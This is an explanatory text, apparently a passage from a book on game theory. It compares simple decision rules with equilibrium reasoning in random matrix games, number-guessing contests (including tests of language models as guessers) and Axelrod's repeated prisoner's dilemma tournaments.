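Dominance-1 and level-1 have the highest average scores, and the gap between them is too small to matter. Level-1 scores this well without using the opponent's payoffs. Maxmax and maxmin are just as simple but score about 10 points lower, so simplicity alone doesn't explain level-1's success. Maxmax and maxmin use only one payoff per action, while level-1 uses all of the player's own payoffs.

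Equilibrium play and social maximum do best when interests agree. These games often have a cell that is very good for both players, and two players who aim for it will usually reach it. Two social-maximum players average 114 against each other, but a social-maximum player who meets a random opponent averages only 11, compared with 26 for level-1. *Strategic uncertainty and incomplete information* (2019), an earlier chapter on the same simulation, reports a similar weakness in equilibrium play, which did well only when most opponents matched its assumptions.

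Level-1 can do badly when interests conflict. Its worst-case score in those games is −23.5, below the random player's −15.3. That score comes against the level-2 opponent, who foresees the level-1 player's choice and makes his best reply, which tends to be bad for her. When interests agree, his best reply tends to be good for her too, and she averages 74 against him, her highest score against any opponent. Maxmin is the safest policy in conflicting games, with a worst-case score of 3.8.

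Spiliopoulos and Hertwig conclude that their findings challenge Sterelny's objection that simple rules falter in competition. The rules' average scores support that conclusion, but level-1 did falter when the opponent knew the rule, which partly supports Sterelny.

### Why equal weighting works

A level-1 player treats all her opponent's actions as equally likely, which is false for nearly every opponent in the simulation. The assumption still works well because she usually can't tell from the payoffs she looks at which actions he favours.

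Suppose the two players' payoffs are unrelated and the column player looks only at his own. His choice then has nothing to do with the row player's payoffs. If she looks only at her own payoffs, every column is equally likely from her point of view, so the expected payoff of each of her actions is its average across the columns. Level-1, which picks the action with the highest average, is therefore the best she can do without studying his payoffs, whatever his policy. The simulation results fit this closely. When interests were unrelated, level-1 averaged 24.1 against random opponents, 24.5 against maxmax, 23.8 against maxmin and 24.0 against other level-1 players.

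A level-2 player studies the opponent's payoffs but relies on one particular way of predicting the opponent's choice from them. When the players' interests were unrelated, she averaged 74.5 against level-1 opponents and 72.6 against dominance-1 opponents, but only between 8 and 27 against each of the other types. If she predicts the wrong column, the only advantage of her action may be a high payoff that she won't get.

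Level-1 players also never choose a dominated action, since an action with a higher payoff in every column has a higher average too. Avoiding dominated actions doesn't require any belief about the opponent. Dominance-1 players also assume that the opponent will avoid his own dominated actions. This assumption matters mainly in small games, because about half of the games with two to five actions contain a dominated action, compared with 8% of those with ten actions and almost none of those with twenty.

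Averaging also works well when some payoffs are missing. In a game with 20 actions, a wrong guess about one payoff shifts a row's average by only a twentieth of the error, whereas it can make a false equilibrium appear or hide a real one. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig measured how often players with missing payoffs made the choice they would have made with full information. When interests conflicted, level-1 players, who choose by average payoff, did so 37% of the time. Equilibrium players did so 17% of the time, barely above the 14% for random choice. Such consistency doesn't guarantee high earnings, since players who aimed for equal payoffs were the most consistent, at 39%, but earned almost nothing.

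The researchers also ran versions of the simulation in which players were missing only their opponent's payoffs. This helped level-1, which doesn't use the opponent's payoffs. In another version, some actions were better than others on average, as is common outside the laboratory. Level-1 and dominance-1 did better relative to the other policies in that version, because a good action is more likely to give a high payoff whatever the opponent does. With no payoffs missing, though, equilibrium players also tended to find the good actions, and the gap between the policies shrank.

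### Was equilibrium play given a fair test?

The equilibrium player in the simulation used only pure equilibria, in which both players settle on a single action. If a game had several, the player chose the one with the highest total payoff. This assumption is generous because it lets two equilibrium players coordinate without talking. If a game had none, the player chose at random.

When interests conflicted, 21% of games with two actions had no pure equilibrium, as did 55% of those with four and 93% of those with twenty. The equilibrium policy chose randomly in these games, so much of its low score in games with conflicting interests comes from random play. Its random choices also helped its competitors, since level-1 is by definition the best response to a random opponent.

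Spiliopoulos and Hertwig checked this by repeating the comparison for games with at least one pure equilibrium. The equilibrium policy's average score then came within 5% of the best, whether interests conflicted, agreed or were unrelated. It shared the lead with social maximum when interests agreed, and with level-1 and dominance-1 otherwise. On worst-case performance, it still clearly trailed level-1 and dominance-1. The simulation therefore gives good evidence that simple rules can match equilibrium play on average, with less effort and information. But the wide gap in the overall scores comes largely from games with no pure equilibrium for the policy to play.

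The researchers left out mixed equilibria because finding all the equilibria of a single game with 20 actions took more than eight hours of computing, and because they doubt that people choose at random in a game they will play once. These are good reasons if the aim is to describe people, but they matter less for judging how well equilibrium play can do, especially since a player needs only one equilibrium and can usually find one much faster.

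Leaving out mixed strategies also removes equilibrium theory's main protection against a hostile opponent. A row player who can see all her own payoffs can treat the game as zero-sum, as if her opponent only wanted to hurt her, and play the mixed strategy with the highest guaranteed average payoff. The payoffs are spread symmetrically around 0 and both players have the same number of actions, so neither side has an advantage and her guarantee averages 0 over many games. A level-1 player averages −23.5 against level-2 opponents when interests conflict. The comparison is rough because the −23.5 includes games with missing payoffs, but the guarantee holds against any opponent, even one who has worked out her strategy. Maxmin's worst-case score of 3.8 is higher, but it covers only the ten opponents in the simulation.

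### How the mix of opponents decides between rules and forecasts

The ranking of level-1 above level-2 depends on how opponents are weighted. Level-2 players do best against level-1 and dominance-1, and the average score counts those two as one opponent. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig say that without this adjustment the results are similar, with a small boost for level-2. But if all ten opponents are equally likely, the payoffs they report for each pair of policies give level-2 the highest average, at 30.0, compared with 27.5 for dominance-1 and 27.2 for level-1.

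The adjustment has some justification, because level-1 and dominance-1 are almost the same policy in large games and listing a policy twice shouldn't change the result. But a player's payoff depends on the share of her opponents who use level-1, which a list of policies doesn't show. The same pairwise payoffs imply that level-2 earns more than level-1 once about 15% of opponents use level-1, if the rest are spread evenly over the other policies apart from dominance-1. Level-2 can therefore do better even when its forecast is wrong about most opponents, because it earns about 53 points more than level-1 against a level-1 opponent and about 10 fewer on average against the others.

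People probably use level-1 often enough for this to matter. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig list 11 analyses of laboratory experiments. Level-1 was the most common policy, or tied for most common, in six, and equilibrium play was never the most common. But these experiments mostly used small games with no missing payoffs, and Zhu, Peterson and colleagues found in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) that how well people reason about others depends on the complexity of the game.

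Dominance-1 still has a higher robustness score than level-2, 81 to 65. The score records only whether a policy ranks above the others for a given mix, not by how much. Level-2 is often slightly behind and occasionally far ahead, so it does better on average payoff than on rank. A player who cares about her total earnings over many games should give more weight to the payoffs.

If players can change policy as they gain experience, no level stays best for long. The pairwise payoffs for conflicting games show why:

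| If every opponent plays | The policy that earns most against them | Its average payoff | What the opponents earn against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | Level-2 | 66 | 10 |
| Level-2 | Level-3 | 74 | 7 |
| Level-3 | Dominance-1 | 19 | 8 |
| Dominance-1 | Level-2 | 64 | 11 |

The sequence is circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the same happens when interests are unrelated. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig expect level-1 and dominance-1 to remain important even if players learn, partly because more elaborate reasoning takes effort. They also expect that social maximum or equilibrium play could take over a population once enough people use it, since each does very well against itself. Both predictions are conjectures, because the simulation did not include learning. The circular pattern suggests that level-1 is safest when strangers meet only once and know nothing about each other's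 habits. If a population becomes known for playing level-1, newcomers can exploit the habit even though no two people meet twice.

### Do people choose rules that suit their games?

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig argue that people use rules such as level-1 because the rules work, not just because equilibrium reasoning is too hard. The policies that are common in experiments tend to score well in their simulation. But level-1 is also one of the easiest policies to use, so this match alone can't show why people use it. A better test is to change the environment and see whether people change their rules.

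*Rational Heuristics for One-Shot Games* (Callaway, Griffiths and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2023) reports an experiment in which 600 people each played 50 different games with three actions per player. In every game, they played against a randomly chosen member of their group of 30. The two players' payoffs were strongly positively correlated (0.9) in half of the groups and strongly negatively correlated (−0.9) in the other half. Late in the experiment, everyone also played the same four comparison games. In each of these, one action could lead to the best joint outcome but paid very little if the other player did something else.

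| Comparison game | Is the best joint outcome an equilibrium? | Chose the action leading to it: common-interest groups | Competing-interest groups | Average payoff: common-interest groups | Competing-interest groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 64% | 25% | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 2 (a prisoner's dilemma with an extra action) | no | 53% | 34% | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | yes | 62% | 32% | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 4 | no | 58% | 21% | 5.2 | 3.4 |

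People used to common interests aimed for the joint outcome much more often, and earned more as a group. Callaway and colleagues' explanation is that people learn which rules usually work and carry them over to new games. Looking for an outcome good for both players works when interests agree, and looking for a high guaranteed payoff works when they conflict.

A forecaster might have behaved the same way in some of these games. In the first, the joint action was the best response to how the common-interest groups played, and the safest action was the best response to how the competing-interest groups played, so people may have learned what to expect from their group. Such expectations can't explain why people chose the joint action in the second and fourth games, where another action pays at least as much whatever the opponent does. Against the choices of the common-interest groups, people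 who chose the joint action gave up about 1 point in the second game and 1.4 in the fourth.

The players may have followed a habit that had served them well, or they may have come to care about the other players' earnings. Callaway and colleagues compared the two explanations by fitting models to the early games and predicting the later ones. Their own model assumes that people use the rules that best balance payoff against mental effort. It correctly predicted the most common action in 88% of the test games, compared with 80% for a model in which players reason at levels 0 to 2 and make errors. The advantage came mostly from the common-interest groups. Adding concern for others to the level-based model improved its predictions for those groups, but Callaway and colleagues' model still did better. In the competing-interest groups, the level-based model predicted about as well as theirs, with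 or without that addition.

### What feedback teaches

Players of one-shot games can still learn from one game to the next if they see the results. *Distracting from Equilibrium* (Di Guida, Marchiori and colleagues, 2024) shows that when players make more equilibrium choices over time, they may be learning a simple rule. Economists often take such an increase as a sign that people are learning to reason about equilibria.

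In one example, each player has two actions. The top row pays both players 1 in the left column and 3 in the right. The bottom row pays the row player 4 and the column player 2 on the left, and 2 and 4 on the right. The column player always does better on the right, so a row player who anticipates this chooses the top row. A row player who just looks for a high and equal payoff also chooses the top row, because of the two 3s. Either kind of row player gets 3 and has reason to think that their method works.

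In the experiment, 827 people played 42 games with three actions per player against a computer program that played the equilibrium. They saw the results only in the middle 14 games. In some groups, a particular rule picked the same action as the equilibrium in all 14 of these games, while in the other groups it picked a different action. The researchers tested five rules this way: level-1, level-2, maxmax, the best response to a maxmax opponent, and looking for the outcome with high and equal payoffs.

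Equilibrium choices became more common in both kinds of group, by 17 percentage points where the rule had agreed with the equilibrium and by 14 where it hadn't. The groups also differed in how closely they followed the rule afterwards, which these totals don't show. On a scale where 1 means always following it, the average rose by 0.10 in the groups for which the rule had worked and fell by 0.06 in the others.

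Training had a large effect on the use of one rule, which was to look for high and equal payoffs. After training in games where this rule worked, people chose the equilibrium 20 percentage points more often when the rule also selected it, but only 5 points more often when it didn't. Training had almost no effect on how often people used maxmax. Their use of level-1 reasoning changed in the expected directions, but the changes were too small to rule out chance.

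People can learn more than rules of this kind. *Learning in Interactive Decision-Making* cites several experiments in which feedback, watching others or step-by-step training made players reason more strategically, though the results depended on the kinds of games they practised. Di Guida and colleagues also found signs of this, as their participants made more use of level-2 reasoning, which requires thinking about the opponent's choice, after training in games where it worked. They suggest teaching equilibrium reasoning with games in which the common rules fail. If the aim is only to get people to make a particular choice, it may be easier to design the game so that a familiar rule leads to it.

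## Number-guessing contests and forecasts of how people reason

In the random matrix games, the best level of reasoning depended on opponents' levels. A single choice in such a game often reveals little about a player's level, because several levels pick the same action. In a number-guessing contest, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a fixed prize. Each level of reasoning leads to a different number. Economists call this a beauty contest, because John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which entrants had to pick the faces that the other entrants would find prettiest.

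### Why the equilibrium is zero

The average can't exceed 100, so the target, which is two thirds of the average, can't exceed 66.7. A guess above 66.7 is never better than 66.7, so a rational player has no reason to make one. If everyone works this out, no guess is above 66.7 and the target can't exceed 44.4. If everyone also expects the others to work it out, the limit falls to 29.6, and further rounds of the same reasoning lower it to 19.8, 13.2 and so on. Each round multiplies the limit by two thirds, and 0 is the only guess that is never ruled out.

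Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, gives a shorter proof that there is no other equilibrium. If somebody chose a positive number in another equilibrium, two thirds of the average would be below the highest number chosen. The player who chose that number could then improve her chances by going lower, which can't happen in an equilibrium.

A level-k player starts from 50, the average of random guesses, and stops after a few steps of reasoning. A level-1 player guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. Level-2 players guess 22.2, level-3 players 14.8 and level-4 players 9.9.

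With only two players, a guess of 0 can't lose. The target is a third of the sum of the two guesses and their midpoint is half of the sum, so the target is always closer to the lower guess. With three or more players, guessing 0 no longer has this minimax guarantee.

### Too little depth and too much

Nagel ran four sessions of the contest with 15 to 18 people in each. The prize was 20 Deutschmarks (about $13), split in a tie. Each group played four rounds, and after each round Nagel wrote all the guesses and their average on the blackboard. First-round guesses averaged 36.7. Nobody guessed 0 and only about 6% guessed below 10, even counting three further sessions in which the target was half the average.

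Suppose the average is 36, so that the target is 24:

| Player | Guess | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0, on average | 50 | 26 |
| Level 1 | 33.3 | 9.3 |
| Level 2 | 22.2 | 1.8 |
| Level 3 | 14.8 | 9.2 |
| Level 4 | 9.9 | 14.1 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 24 |

Level 3 misses by about as much as level 1, and the equilibrium guess of 0 is only slightly closer to the target than 50. Since only the nearest guess wins, 22.2 wins unless somebody picks a number between 22.2 and 25.8. A guess of 0 wins only if everyone else picks a number above 48. In a group of 16, that would push the average above 45, so 0 cannot win when the average is 36.

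About a quarter of Nagel's players guessed close to 22 in the first round. The best guess, given what the others chose, was about 25, so many people played nearly as well as they could have.

The guesses fell in later rounds, and the best guess fell with them. The table shows the average results of the four sessions and compares the target with the guesses two kinds of forecaster would have made. A level 1 forecaster expects the others to repeat last round's average, and a level 2 forecaster expects all the others to be at level 1. In the first round, both start from 50.

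| Round | Average guess | Target | Level 1 (2/3 of the last average) | Level 2 (4/9 of the last average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 2 | 23.9 | 15.9 | 24.5 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 10.6 | 15.9 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 6.2 | 10.6 | 7.1 |

The level-1 forecast is too high every time because the other players also lower their guesses. Level 2 is within 1 of the target from the second round on, while an equilibrium player is still off by 6 in the last round. Individual sessions were less regular than these averages, and by the fourth round their average guesses ranged from 3.2 to 16.7.

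Nagel found little sign that players learned to reason more deeply. Measured from the previous round's average, level 2 was the most common depth in every later round, so the guesses fell mainly because their starting point fell. A group can therefore approach an equilibrium without any of its members having reasoned that far. Nagel suggests that players followed an adaptive rule. A player who missed the target works out what fraction of the last average she should have guessed, and next time moves her own fraction in that direction. This rule fitted 73% of the changes by players who had just lost, while the assumption that players always lower their fraction fitted only 58%.

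How deeply a player should reason also depends on the other players. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) collected results from 24 sets of guessing contests. The averages below come from some of the groups that tried to guess two thirds of the average, and the last column shows which level of reasoning would have come closest.

| Group | Average guess | Target | Closest level |
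|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 37.9 | 25.3 | 2 |
| 80-year-olds | 37.0 | 24.7 | 2 |
| US high-school students | 32.5 | 21.7 | 2 |
| Portfolio managers | 24.3 | 16.2 | 3 |
| Newspaper readers | 23.0 | 15.3 | 3 |
| Game theorists | 19.1 | 12.7 | 3 |

The most common guess among the game theorists was 0, which was much too low even in a room full of game theorists.

### What a forecast is worth

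In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer and colleagues, a player who takes k steps of reasoning expects to meet a mixture of people who take fewer steps, rather than people who all take k − 1, and knows their relative proportions. She still believes that nobody reasons as far as she does. The share of players who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

Here τ is the average number of steps. If τ is 1.5, about 22% of players take no steps and guess at random, 33% take one, 25% take two, 13% take three and 7% take more.

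A two-step player thinks that 40% of the others guess at random and 60% guess 33.3, so she expects an average of 40 and guesses 26.7. A three-step player guesses 23.9 and a four-step player 22.8. Further steps hardly change the guess, which never falls below about 22.3. The population's average guess is 33.5, so the target is also 22.3. Extra reasoning does no harm in this model because even the deepest thinkers account for the many people who think less.

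The best-fitting value of τ for each contest averaged 1.6 across the 24 contests, but ranged from 0 to 4.9. Camerer and colleagues recommend 1.5 as a general guess for new games.

They also measured how much money such a forecast would make:

economic value = earnings from best-responding to a theory's forecast − what the players actually earned on average

They calculated this for five sets of experiments. For each set, they estimated τ from the other four, so the forecast was not based on the choices it predicted. The upper limit is the value of a perfect forecast, which uses the actual frequencies of the other players' choices.

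| Games | Players' actual earnings | Value of a perfect forecast | Value of the cognitive hierarchy forecast | Value of the equilibrium forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix games (Stahl and Wilson) | 195 | 48 | 13 | 5 |
| Matrix games (Cooper and Van Huyck) | 586 | 78 | 55 | 30 |
| Matrix games (Costa-Gomes and colleagues) | 264 | 42 | 22 | 15 |
| 22 games with mixed equilibria | 328 | 380 | 132 | −17 |
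| Deciding whether to enter a market | 118 | 58 | 10 | 2 |

If the players had been in equilibrium, they would already have been best-responding to each other, and using the equilibrium forecast would have added nothing to their earnings. In four of the five sets, it would have raised earnings, though the cognitive hierarchy forecast would have raised them more. In the games with mixed equilibria, a player who used the equilibrium forecast would have earned about 5% less than the participants did without it.

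One of these games, from an experiment by Binmore, Swierzbinski and Proulx, shows what can go wrong. It is zero-sum, and the table gives the row player's payoffs.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Middle | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In equilibrium, the column player chooses Right two thirds of the time and Left and Centre a sixth each. Every row then earns −1/3 on average, so a row player who believes this forecast has no reason to prefer one row to another. Actual column players chose Right 83% of the time, Left 13% and Centre 4%. Bottom earned −0.17 against them, Middle −0.57 and Top −0.75. The cognitive hierarchy forecast was 84% Right and 8% each for Left and Centre, which makes Bottom clearly the best choice, though row players chose it least often.

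Economic value measures how useful equilibrium is as a forecast, which is different from how well an equilibrium strategy does. The row player's equilibrium strategy is to choose Bottom two thirds of the time and Top and Middle one sixth of the time each. This earns −0.33 on average whatever the column player does, while row players in practice earned about −0.5. Row players could therefore have done better on average by using the equilibrium strategy, even though the forecast behind it gave them no guidance.

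The figures also depend on only one player using the forecast. If everyone in the guessing contest used the cognitive hierarchy model and guessed 22.3, the target would drop to 14.9 and every guess would be too high.

### When a few naive players change the outcome

Suppose most players in a game are sophisticated and a few are naive. Whether the naive ones matter depends on how a player's best response changes when the others change their choices. Choices are strategic complements if the best response moves in the same direction as the others' choices, and strategic substitutes if it moves in the opposite direction. Guesses in the contest are complements, since a higher average calls for a higher guess. Competing firms' production levels are usually substitutes, since a firm does best to produce less when its rivals produce more.

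The economists Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, asked whether naive or sophisticated people have the disproportionately large effect when choices are complements. The guessing contest gives a simple case. Suppose a share s of a large group naively guesses 50, and the rest know this and guess the target x. Then

x = 2/3 × (50s + (1 − s)x), which gives x = 100s/(1 + 2s)

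If a fifth of the group is naive, the sophisticated players guess 14.3 and the average is 21.4. If they had stayed at 0, the average would have been only 10. Their higher guesses more than double the naive players' effect on the average, but they are right to guess higher because anyone who stays at 0 loses.

Guesses are substitutes if the target is instead 50 minus two thirds of the average. The equilibrium is then 30, because two thirds of 30 is 20 and 50 − 20 = 30. Suppose a fifth of the group again guesses 50 points above the equilibrium.

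| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 30 |
| Guess of the naive fifth | 50 | 80 |
| Average if the others play the equilibrium | 10 | 40 |
| Best guess for the others | 14.3 | 25.7 |
| Resulting average | 21.4 | 36.5 |
| Shift from the equilibrium | 21.4 | 6.5 |

The naive players make the same mistake in both games, but it moves the average more than three times as far when guesses are complements.

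Sophisticated players can sometimes fully offset the mistakes of players who don't think ahead. Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to enter a market with room for 60 sellers. Entrants earn 1 each if there is room for all of them and nothing otherwise, while those who stay out earn 0.5. If 20 people enter without thinking, the total is still 60 as long as the other 80 foresee this and only 40 of them enter. In laboratory versions of this game, the number of entrants rises and falls closely with the room available, even though the players can't communicate. Daniel Kahneman wrote that to a psychologist "it looks like magic". However, slightly too many people enter small markets and too few enter large ones.

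An experiment by Fehr and Tyran, which Camerer and colleagues reanalyse, compared games in which prices were substitutes with games in which they were complements. People in groups of four chose prices from 1 to 30, and the equilibrium price was 11 for some players and 14 for others. The median choices were exactly 11 and 14 when prices were substitutes, but 21 and 22.5 when prices were complements. A player who relied on equilibrium to predict the others would have done well in the first game and badly in the second, although both had the same equilibrium.

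Camerer and Fehr (2006), in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, apply similar reasoning to selfishness. A selfish minority can make a whole group uncooperative if its behaviour gives the others a reason to copy it, and a cooperative minority can have the opposite effect. The stag hunt shows how small the minority can be. As before, a hunter should hunt stag only if she is more than 75% sure that all the others will too. Suppose each of the others has a 5% chance of hunting hare. With one partner, she can be 95% sure and should hunt stag. With nine partners, the chance that all of them hunt stag is 0.95⁹, or 63%, so she should hunt hare, and so should the others, who face the same odds.

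### Predicting first choices from data

A player who meets an opponent only once can still learn how people in general behave, even if she can't learn that opponent's habits. Zhu, Peterson, Enke and Griffiths tested how well such general behavior can be learned, using 93,460 choices by 4,673 people. Each person played 20 matrix games with two actions per player, met a new opponent every time, and saw no results until the end. The experiment covered 2,416 games, counting each matrix twice, once from each player's side. Every game had at least one pure equilibrium.

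The researchers trained a neural network to predict, from the payoffs alone, what share of people would choose each action. They then scored simpler theories on a scale from 0%, for predicting no better than chance, to 100%, for predicting as well as the network.

| Theory | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1, with random errors and a dislike of risk | 82% |
| Level 2, with a dislike of risk and amounts of error that depend on the game | 96% |
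| The same, with a mixture of levels that also depends on the game | 97% |

The first two theories treat every game alike. The other two use small neural networks to estimate how error-prone people are in each game, and how error-prone they expect their opponents to be. With these estimates, they predict nearly as well as the full network, which is much harder to interpret. Most of the improvement came from accounting for differences between games in how well people could find their best response. Differences in what they expected of their opponents mattered less.

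Zhu and colleagues looked for features of a game's payoffs that went with more errors. Games were harder when the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning to find, or when comparing two actions meant weighing several gains against several losses. Difficulty also depended on how widely the payoffs varied, how unequal they were between the players, and whether the equilibrium was also the outcome that paid best. The researchers combined these features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new people. In games with a higher index, people took longer and were less sure they had chosen well, though these correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24). Their choices also depended less on which action had the higher expected payoff.

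This last result is useful to a forecaster because the more error-prone people are, the closer their choices come to an even split, and the less a player loses by assuming that all the opponent's actions are equally likely. Level 1 should therefore be a better guide in complicated games than in simple ones, at least against first-time players. However, the 22% score for equilibrium measures how well it predicts, not how much an equilibrium player would have earned.

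### Language models as guessers

A player with a sophisticated forecast can still lose the guessing contest by overrating the other players. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) found that five language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, tended to do this. They tested the models on 16 versions of the contest based on earlier experiments with people, and collected 50 answers from each model in each version. They told the models whom they were playing against but gave them no feedback.

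The models changed their guesses sensibly when the rules or the opponents changed. But they guessed closer to the equilibrium than the people in the original experiments had, and Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models treat their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models often lose as a result, whether playing against first-year students or experienced scientists. In the example with an average of 36, a player who mistakes a group of level-1 reasoners for level-3 reasoners guesses 9.9 instead of 22.2, which is much further from the winning number.

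Yet none of the five models identified 0 as a guess that can't lose in the two-player contest, the only version in which the equilibrium guess is always safe. People often miss this too. Alekseenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 10% of undergraduates and 37% of people at academic conferences on economics and decision-making chose 0 against a single opponent.

People can overrate language models in the same way. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants played a three-player contest against GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, which were already old models. Both models guessed 50. Any guess below 50, including 0, beats two opponents who both choose 50, so participants who expected the models to reason their way to the equilibrium were not hurt by their mistake. In a larger group with more varied guesses, the same mistake could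 have made them lose the prize.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a wide range of tasks about human behaviour. One task was to win the guessing contest against the recorded guesses of real players. In the tasks that involved predicting people's behaviour, general-purpose models predicted the average better than models trained specially on behavioural data did, but they underestimated how much people differ.

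Expecting everyone to act like the typical player may do little harm in the guessing contest, because the target depends only on the average. It would matter more in the stag hunt with nine partners, where a forecaster who made this assumption would hunt stag and earn about 2.5 on average, but would have earned 3 by hunting hare.

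## The repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments

A player's guess in a large guessing contest has little effect on what the others choose, but in a repeated game the opponent sees every move and can respond to it. A forecaster therefore has to predict how he will react to her choices. She can find out only by making those choices, and some may provoke him. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), reported a computer tournament in which this kind of forecasting did badly. One program, DOWNING, estimated how its opponents responded to its moves and then chose the moves with the highest predicted score. It came tenth, while a rule that copied the opponent's last move came first.

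### Why players defect when they know the last round

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The tournament used these payoffs:

| | He cooperates | He defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | hers 3, his 3 | hers 0, his 5 |
| She defects | hers 5, his 0 | hers 1, his 1 |

Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. The only equilibrium of a single round is therefore for both to defect, although each would earn more if both cooperated.

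Suppose two players know they will play 200 rounds. In round 200 neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 199 can change that, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two players who follow this equilibrium reasoning therefore earn 200 points each, while two players who always cooperate earn 600 each.

Always defecting guarantees a player at least 1 point a round, and never less than the opponent gets. But an opponent who punishes defection can hold the player close to that minimum. If nobody knows which round will be the last, players can't reason backward from it, and cooperation can also be an equilibrium as long as the game is likely to last long enough.

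### Axelrod's two tournaments

Axelrod received 14 programs for the first tournament, mostly from experts in game theory, and added one called RANDOM that cooperated half the time. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. He ranked the programs by average points per match.

The winner was tit for tat, an adaptive rule submitted by Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It can never outscore its opponent, because it defects only after the opponent has defected, but it also never finishes more than 5 points behind.

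| Rank | Program | Average score | Score against DOWNING |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tit for tat | 504 | 597 |
| 2 | Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 601 |
| 3 | Nydegger | 486 | 158 |
| 7 | Friedman | 473 | 207 |
| 10 | DOWNING | 391 | 202 |
| 15 | RANDOM | 276 | 102 |

No entry defected in every round. That strategy would have earned 204 points against tit for tat, 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that are never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last few rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401.

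The second tournament drew 62 entries from six countries. The entrants had read a detailed report on the first, and this time they didn't know how long the matches would be. Each pair played five matches, which averaged 151 rounds. Anyone could have entered tit for tat, which had won the first tournament, but only Rapoport did, and it won again. Fourteen of the top 15 programs were nice.

The exception, HARRINGTON, came eighth by exploiting weaker programs. Axelrod then simulated a series of further tournaments in which each program became more or less common according to its score. HARRINGTON spread for about 200 generations and then declined as the programs it exploited disappeared. By generation 1,000 it was extinct, and tit for tat was the most common program.

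### How DOWNING spoiled its own forecasts

DOWNING kept two estimates about its opponent. Call p the probability that the opponent cooperates after DOWNING has cooperated, and q the probability that the opponent cooperates after DOWNING has defected. In the long run, its options have these average payoffs per round:

always cooperate: 3p

always defect: 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q

alternate between the two: (1 + 4p + 3q)/2

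Against tit for tat, p is 1 and q is 0. Cooperating then earns 3, alternating 2.5 and defecting 1, so a program using these values would cooperate throughout. If an opponent's moves don't depend on DOWNING's, p and q are equal and defecting is always best.

DOWNING started with both estimates at 0.5, in effect treating its opponent as unresponsive. On that assumption, cooperating was worth 1.5 and defecting 3, so it defected in round 1. It defected again in round 2, because it had to choose before its opponent had responded to its first move. From round 3 on, it replaced each starting value with an estimate based on observed play as soon as it had any evidence for that estimate.

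The moves below come from working through the rule by hand. C stands for cooperate and D for defect, and DOWNING's move comes first in each pair. Friedman's program cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects for the rest of the match.

| Round | Against tit for tat | Against Friedman | Against another DOWNING |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, C | D, C | D, D |
| 2 | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| 3 | C, D | C, D | C, C |
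| 4 | C, C | C, D | D, D |
| 5 to 200 | C, C | D, D | D, D |
| Total points | 597, 597 | 202, 207 | 202, 202 |

These totals exactly match the scores that Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reprint from the tournament. (Amnon Rapoport is not the Rapoport who submitted tit for tat.)

In all three matches, the opponent defects in round 2, right after DOWNING's first defection, and DOWNING lowers q to 0. Cooperating is now worth 1.5 and defecting 1, so DOWNING cooperates in round 3. Tit for tat cooperates in response in round 4, p rises to 1, and the two cooperate for the rest of the match. Friedman's program keeps defecting because DOWNING defected in round 1. DOWNING then estimates that cooperation gets it nothing, which is now true but was false before its first move.

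Two copies of DOWNING do badly against each other for a different reason. Both cooperate in round 3, and each counts the other's cooperation as a response to its own defection in round 2. That raises q to one half and makes defecting look best again, so both defect in round 4. Each then records a defection right after its own cooperation, and p falls to 0. With p at 0, DOWNING never cooperates again, so it never gets to observe another response to cooperation. Each copy loses almost 400 points because of that one misleading observation.

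Axelrod found that DOWNING would have won by a large margin if it had started by assuming its opponents were responsive. It would then have cooperated from the first round with all eight nice programs and with its own copy, earning about 600 points from each. If its other six scores had stayed the same, its average would have been about 550 instead of 391.

DOWNING's opening defections also helped decide who won, which is why Axelrod called it a kingmaker. Tit for tat and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program got DOWNING to cooperate again, and each scored about 600 points against it. The other six nice programs scored between 158 and 309. Without DOWNING's matches, Nydegger's program has the highest average, at 509 points, and tit for tat is second with 498.

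### The hopeful version in the second tournament

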